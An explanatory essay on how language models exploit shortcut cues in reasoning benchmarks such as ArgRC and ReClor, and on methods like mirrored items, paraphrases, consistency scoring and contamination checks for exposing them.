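Training a model on a test's items can teach it how the annotators used the labels. It can also teach the model a shortcut, a feature of the items that predicts the right answer without the reasoning the test is meant to require. The best-documented example is in ArgRC, the warrant-choice test on which Ryu and colleagues' best model scored 92.6%.

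### Two warrants that lead to opposite claims

Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues built ArgRC from readers' comments on New York Times debates (*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, 2017). Each item has the title and a short description of the debate, along with a reason, a claim and two warrants. One warrant connects the reason to the claim, and the other connects the reason to the opposite claim.

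In one argument, the claim is that declawing cats should be illegal, and the reason is that cats need their claws for defence and instinct. The right warrant is that most house cats face enemies, and the wrong one is that most don't, which would make the claws less necessary and declawing easier to defend.

Crowd workers wrote the wrong warrant first. They saw the reason next to the opposite claim and had to invent an assumption that would connect the two. Workers then changed as few words as possible to turn this assumption into a warrant for the original claim. The two warrants therefore share most of their words, which stops a model from finding the answer by picking the warrant that sounds more like the rest of the argument. As a result, however, the warrants often differ by little more than a "not".

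To find out how hard the task is for people, the researchers gave 173 participants ten questions each from a sample of 100 test items. The average score was 79.8%, and participants with extensive training in reasoning, logic or argumentation averaged 90.9%. General education and familiarity with the topic made almost no difference. The researchers' best program scored 56.0% on the 444 test items.

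One of their baselines did not use the reason or the claim. It estimated how probable the wording of each warrant was and chose the less probable one, because a sentence made by editing another may read less naturally. This was correct for 61.7% of the development items but only 50.0% of the test items. So in at least part of the dataset, some answers could be predicted from the wording of the warrants alone.

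### What BERT learned

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 Google language model, on ArgRC 20 times from different random starting points. The best run scored 77.0%, less than three points below untrained people, and the median was 71.2%. They found these scores suspicious. For example, answering an item about whether Google is a harmful monopoly requires knowing what a search engine is and how consumer choice bears on monopoly, and nothing in the training had supplied that knowledge.

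They therefore looked for words that predicted the answer, using two measures:

- **Coverage** is the share of items in which the word appears in one warrant but not the other.
- **Productivity** is the share of those items in which the warrant containing the word is the right one.

The strongest single cue was "not", with 66% coverage and 65% productivity in the training set. A program that chose the warrant with "not" whenever only one had it, and otherwise guessed, would get 60% of the training items right (0.66 × 0.65 + 0.34 × 0.5). On the test set, productivity is only 52% and the same program would score 51.5%, so "not" alone explains very little of BERT's test score. Niven and Kao found weaker cues in other common words, such as "is", "do" and "are", and BERT can combine many of them.

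In a more convincing experiment, they trained and tested BERT on the warrants alone, without the reason or the claim, so it had no argument to follow. Its best score was still 71.2%, and its median was 67.5%.

Niven and Kao attribute the six points between 71% and 77% to further cues in the reasons and claims, because adding the reasons raised the best score by four points and adding the claims raised it by two. This calculation is unreliable because it compares the best of 20 runs in each condition. The median fell when they added only the reasons (to 57.4%) or only the claims (to 50.3%). But the medians support the same general conclusion, since BERT's median was only 3.7 points higher when it saw the whole argument instead of just the warrants.

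### Mirroring the items

The design of ArgRC makes it possible to cancel the cues. The wrong warrant supports the opposite claim, so reversing the claim makes it the right one. Here is the item about cats with its mirror image:

| | Original item | Mirrored item |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Cats need their claws for defence and instinct | Same |
| Claim | It should be illegal to declaw cats | It should be legal to declaw cats |
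| Right warrant | Most house cats face enemies | Most house cats don't face enemies |
| Wrong warrant | Most house cats don't face enemies | Most house cats face enemies |

A program that reads only the warrants, or the warrants and the reason but not the claim, has to give the same answer to both items in each pair, so it gets exactly one right.

Niven and Kao trained BERT on the original items and tested it on the originals and their mirror images together. Its best score was 53.3% and its median 50.5%. They conclude that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension".

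BERT could have scored 50% by guessing at random or by relying on the wording of the warrants. If the wording still led it to the right answer on 71% of the original items, it would have got about 29% of the mirrored ones right, for an average of 50%. In either case, BERT was not using the claim to decide which warrant fits.

The experiment is weaker evidence about what BERT could have learned from better data, because the shortcut worked on the original training set. When Niven and Kao also trained BERT on mirrored items, it did better than chance, but they attributed this to other word patterns that link claims with warrants. In 2017, Habernal and colleagues had already added mirrored items to the training set, and their simpler models then did no better than guessing.

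Researchers found a similar problem in natural language inference. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) introduced sentence pairs on which simple rules of thumb give the wrong answer. One such rule is to accept any conclusion that reuses the premise's words, which would mean accepting that "the clerk thanked the judge" follows from "the judge thanked the clerk". Four models, including BERT, scored far below chance on these pairs, in most cases barely above 0%.

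### Do later models pass the mirrored version?

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested nine models on both versions without training them on ArgRC. They joined each warrant to the reason and the claim, and counted the text with the higher average probability per word as the model's choice. RoBERTa-large did best on the mirrored version, with 59.9%. All nine models scored slightly higher on the mirrored version than on the original. This fits Niven and Kao's explanation, because the models had not learned the cues in ArgRC's training set and so did not lose accuracy when the cues disappeared.

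In 2025, Ku, Shin and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on the original items without solved examples (*Multi-Agent LLM Debate Unveils the Premise Left Unsaid*). They also had two copies of the model each choose a warrant and take turns defending it until the copies agreed or reached ten rounds. The table shows these results alongside earlier and later ones.

| Model | Trained on ArgRC? | Original items | With mirrored items |
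|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, best run (2019) | Yes | 77.0% | 53.3% |
| RoBERTa-large (2019) | No | 54.3% | 59.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2025) | No | 79.3% | – |
| Two copies of GPT-4o-mini debating (2025) | No | 86.9% | – |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct (2026) | No | 71.7% | – |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on Arguinas first (2026) | Yes | 92.6% | – |

No one seems to have published scores for current models on the mirrored items, so the 92.6% is hard to interpret. It is 21 points higher than BERT's best score from the warrants alone, and a model that relied only on the cues BERT used could not have reached it. But a stronger model may find more cues. Niven and Kao noticed that BERT had already learned when to ignore "not" and use other words instead, and warned that controlling for cues would become more important as models improved.

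GPT-4o-mini's 79.3% is in some ways better evidence of reasoning than Qwen's 92.6%, because nobody trained GPT-4o-mini on items with the same cues. The base version of Qwen3-4B scored 86.5% after training on ArgRC alone, about 15 points more than the instruction-tuned version scored without that training. Some of that gap may come from learning what the task requires and some from learning the cues. Testing the trained models on the warrants alone, and then on mirrored items, would help separate these two effects and would take little effort.

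Counting pairs instead of single items would be best for the second test, because a model that ignores the claim gets half the items right but none of the pairs.

### Altering exam questions

Models can also take shortcuts on multiple-choice exams. Yu and colleagues' models answered more than 40% of ReClor's questions correctly from the answer options alone. Withholding the passage is one of several ways researchers look for shortcuts.

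The simplest test is to change the order of the options, which exposes order bias. In the LSAT study, shuffling made no meaningful difference to the 2025 reasoning models. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) reports that two fine-tuned models lost 1.0 and 1.2 points on other multiple-choice questions. That test was fairly mild, because it moved only the wrong options.

A harder alteration is to make "none of the above" the right answer. The model then has to reject every other option, whereas on an ordinary question it can pick the one that seems least bad. *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (2023) used this option in extra questions about ReClor passages. When it was the right answer, a model prompted with solved examples chose it only 32.0% of the time. Its accuracy was 40.9% if one of the examples had "none of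 the above" as its answer and 13.7% otherwise. So part of the failure came from the choice of examples, but the model got most of these questions wrong even with a suitable one.

Researchers can also keep the options and change the question so that a different option becomes correct. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) instructs a language model to rewrite the question so that the option just before the original answer is the only correct one. In the question about gritting cycle paths, the original answer was D, that fewer people cycled last winter. Option C was that the hospital treated more pedestrians than cyclists for falls. The new question could ask which option most weakens the claim that cyclists were the largest group of people treated for falls. The correct answer would then be C, and a model that still chose D would be responding to something other than the question.

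Paraphrasing a question keeps the right answer the same. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reworded 250 ReClor questions, changing the vocabulary or grammar in some versions and adding irrelevant sentences in others. An AI system screened 746 of the rewordings and approved 707. It rejected 18 for changing the meaning and 10 for faulty grammar or breaking the rules, and it was unsure about 11. The researchers call the approved versions "not certified semantic equivalents" because no perfect check of meaning exists.

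The study tested each model only on questions that it had answered correctly in the original wording. This is useful for studying how an answer goes wrong inside a model, but reading the results as ordinary accuracy would exaggerate the effect of rewording. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, whatever the wording. If we keep only the questions it got right the first time, it will still get about 10% of them wrong when they are reworded, and rewording will seem to have lowered its accuracy from 100% to about 90%.

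Another approach is to replace a statement with a logically equivalent one that is harder to read. For example, "Everyone who cycles wears a helmet" could become "Nobody who doesn't wear a helmet cycles." *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) introduces a program that does this and a test called LogiQAte. It reports that the rewriting consistently weakened the models' reasoning, and concludes that models depend on "surface-level patterns rather than genuine understanding". The drop shows that wording matters. But people also find the second helmet sentence harder, and we would not normally say that someone who had trouble with it didn't understand the first.

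### Requiring correct answers in every version

Most altered tests compare a model's average accuracy before and after the change, which can hide changes in individual answers. If rewording makes a model miss 50 questions it used to get right and get right 50 it used to miss, its accuracy stays the same. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) instead requires a model to answer every version of the same problem correctly, and to keep doing so as the problem gets bigger, because the rule for solving it does not change.

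Their main test uses people standing in a line. A program picks an order and describes it by comparing neighbours, for example:

- Cal is in front of Dan.
- Amy is in front of Bob.
- Bob is in front of Cal.

The question is whether Amy is in front of Dan, and the answer is yes. The equivalent version states some comparisons in reverse ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles the sentences again. The number of names doubles at each step from 4 to 1,024, with 200 pairs of problems at each size.

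For each pair, a model can get both versions right (R), both wrong (D) or only one right (U). These three shares add up to 1, and

average accuracy = R + U / 2

agreement between versions = R + D

The share of pairs with both answers right is a better measure than agreement alone, since a program that always answered "yes" would agree with itself every time and be right half the time. When Jiang and Zhai disabled selected components of Qwen3-8B, agreement rose from 81% to 93%, but accuracy fell on both versions.

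| Model | Original wording | Equivalent wording | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1% | 89.8% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 94.1% | 87.1% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, no reasoning | 81.4% | 72.9% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9% | 71.4% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, minimal reasoning | 70.0% | 72.0% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no reasoning | 55.6% | 53.3% | 33.2% |

GPT-5-mini's accuracy is about the same for both wordings, but 278 of its answers changed from right to wrong and 314 from wrong to right, which together is a third of all the pairs. These changes nearly cancel out in the averages, so finding them requires comparing the answers within each pair.

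Random variation in a model's answers could produce some of these changes. Jiang and Zhai checked this by shuffling the sentences without rewriting them, which changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Also rewriting all the comparisons lowered accuracy by another 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5, so the wording itself has an effect.

Vocabulary also affects accuracy. When the same lines of people were arranged from left to right instead of front to back, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original wording fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered "yes" to 78% of these questions, although "yes" was right for half of them.

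All of these models answered with little or no reasoning. GPT-5.4 did much better when it could reason first:

| Reasoning effort | Names | Original wording | Equivalent wording | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 1,024 | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| Low | 4 to 1,024 | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% |
| High | 4 to 1,024 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| High | 2,048 | 94.0% | 65.0% | 67.0% |

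Jiang and Zhai also presented the problems with 2,048 names differently, so the greater length may not fully explain the last result. The model had not run out of space to answer.

They correctly conclude that even strong models fail their condition for competence, but the condition is extremely strict, and a person would probably make mistakes long before reaching 1,024 names. They adapt the term "competence" from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguished knowing a language from using it on a particular occasion, partly to explain how people who know the rules of grammar can still get lost in very long sentences. On that view, a model that makes errors on enormous problems may still know the rule but be limited by memory or attention. Errors on small problems are better evidence that it doesn't know the rule. When Qwen3.5-27B answered without reasoning, going from four names to eight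 lowered its agreement between versions from 95% to 79%.

The test also has a shortcut. The question is always about the two people at the ends of the line, and each of them appears in only one comparison. If Amy's comparison puts her in front of someone, she must be first, and a model can ignore the rest. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this and say that their results do not measure multi-step inference. Models could be failing on long lists because they don't find one sentence among a thousand.

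Ordinary fine-tuning on similar problems taught Qwen3.5-9B to answer perfectly for the relations it had practised, such as other kinds of comparison, but left it near chance on "in front of" and "behind", which the researchers had held back from training. The argumentation datasets showed a similar pattern. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, with a bonus for agreeing across versions, raised accuracy on the held-back relation from 55.6% to 81.2%. It helped little with long lists, where the two versions agreed slightly less often than expected by chance.

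### Has the model seen the answers before?

A model can also get a question right because the question and its answer were in its training data, which researchers call contamination. They have several ways to look for it:

- **Searching the training data** for long runs of words from the test. Most companies do not publish their training data, and the search can miss paraphrases and translations.
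- **Asking the model to complete a test item** from its first half. Reproducing the rest word for word is strong evidence that it has seen the item, but failing to do so proves little.
- **Comparing orders.** A model that has seen a dataset file may find the items more probable in their published order than in a random one.
- **Comparing old questions with new ones** written after the model's training data ended. If contamination is inflating the scores, they should drop on the new questions.

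The last method gives the clearest result for exam questions. The leading models could not have seen the April 2025 LSAT, but they scored about as well on its logical reasoning section as on the ten earlier tests. Contamination is therefore unlikely to explain their high scores on such questions. It could still have raised some models' scores on ReClor, whose development questions have public answers.

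Published checks on the argument datasets are hard to find. ArgRC has been on GitHub, with its answers, since before any of the current models were trained. Yet Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored only 71.7% without training on ArgRC's training set, and a model that had memorised the test answers should have done much better. At least for the Qwen models, the scores above 90% seem more likely to come from that training set than from leaked test answers.

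Mirrored items could also help detect memorization. A model that remembered "most house cats face enemies" as the right answer might wrongly choose it again after the claim was reversed. But Niven and Kao's materials have also been online since 2019, so a new test would need newly written pairs.

Generating problems from scratch, as Jiang and Zhai do, avoids leaked answers. But a model may still have been trained on the same type of puzzle, or have learned a shortcut that works on every problem the generator produces.

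### Right answers with wrong reasons

If a model writes out its reasoning, graders can check whether the reasons are good. In the LSAT study, models earned 89% of the available points for their reasons when they chose the right answer, so even some correct answers came with missing or faulty explanations.

Older models did far worse. *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* adds questions to ReClor about why each option is right or wrong. DeBERTa, a text classifier fine-tuned on ReClor, answered 66.0% of the main questions correctly but only 33.1% of the added ones. It scored 56.1% on added questions about why the correct option is correct and 25.0% on those about why a wrong option is wrong. The 25.0% is no better than guessing if the added questions have four options, as ReClor's do.

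One would expect this from a model that has learned to recognise good answers but cannot explain what is wrong with the others. However, DeBERTa had trained only on the main questions, so some of its errors may come from the unfamiliar type of question.

A good explanation doesn't prove that the model reached its answer that way, because a model can write a case for an answer it was given. For example, when Ku and colleagues assigned each copy of GPT-4o-mini a warrant to defend in a debate, the copies often kept defending it even when it was the weaker one. Accuracy was 69.8% when the copies took turns and 72.1% when they argued simultaneously, compared with 79.3% for a single copy without debate.

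### Shortcuts in people and faults in the altered items

People also use shortcuts. Exam coaches teach students to eliminate options with extreme wording, and belief bias is another shortcut. Untrained people got a fifth of ArgRC's questions wrong, so they were evidently not working out every warrant carefully. It would be unfair to say that a model cannot reason because it sometimes uses shortcuts.

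But some shortcuts work more widely than others. Distrusting a statistic without a source is a rule of thumb that works well on most websites. Preferring the warrant with "not" works only because of how crowd workers edited sentences in 2017. A model that relies on it will do no better than chance on a newspaper column, whatever its ArgRC score.

A model can also fail an altered item because the alteration is flawed. One ArgRC argument is that college students' votes matter because students have the best chance of knowing history. The right warrant is that knowing history means we won't repeat it, and the wrong one is that knowing history doesn't mean we will repeat it. In the mirrored version, the second warrant is supposed to show that students' votes don't matter, but it hardly supports that claim, and a careful reader could reasonably reject both options.

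There may be quite a few items like this. Workers rated how logical each wrong warrant was from 0 to 2, and Habernal and colleagues kept those with scores as low as 0.68. Zhou and colleagues probably did not test anyone on the mirrored items. They list a human score of 90.9% for both the original and the mirrored version, but this is the score trained people got on the original items.

Testing people on the altered items too helps explain why a model's score fell. *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations* (2020) did this with Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. If people's scores fall as much as the model's, the new wording is probably harder or faulty. If only the model's score falls, the model was probably relying on something in the old wording.
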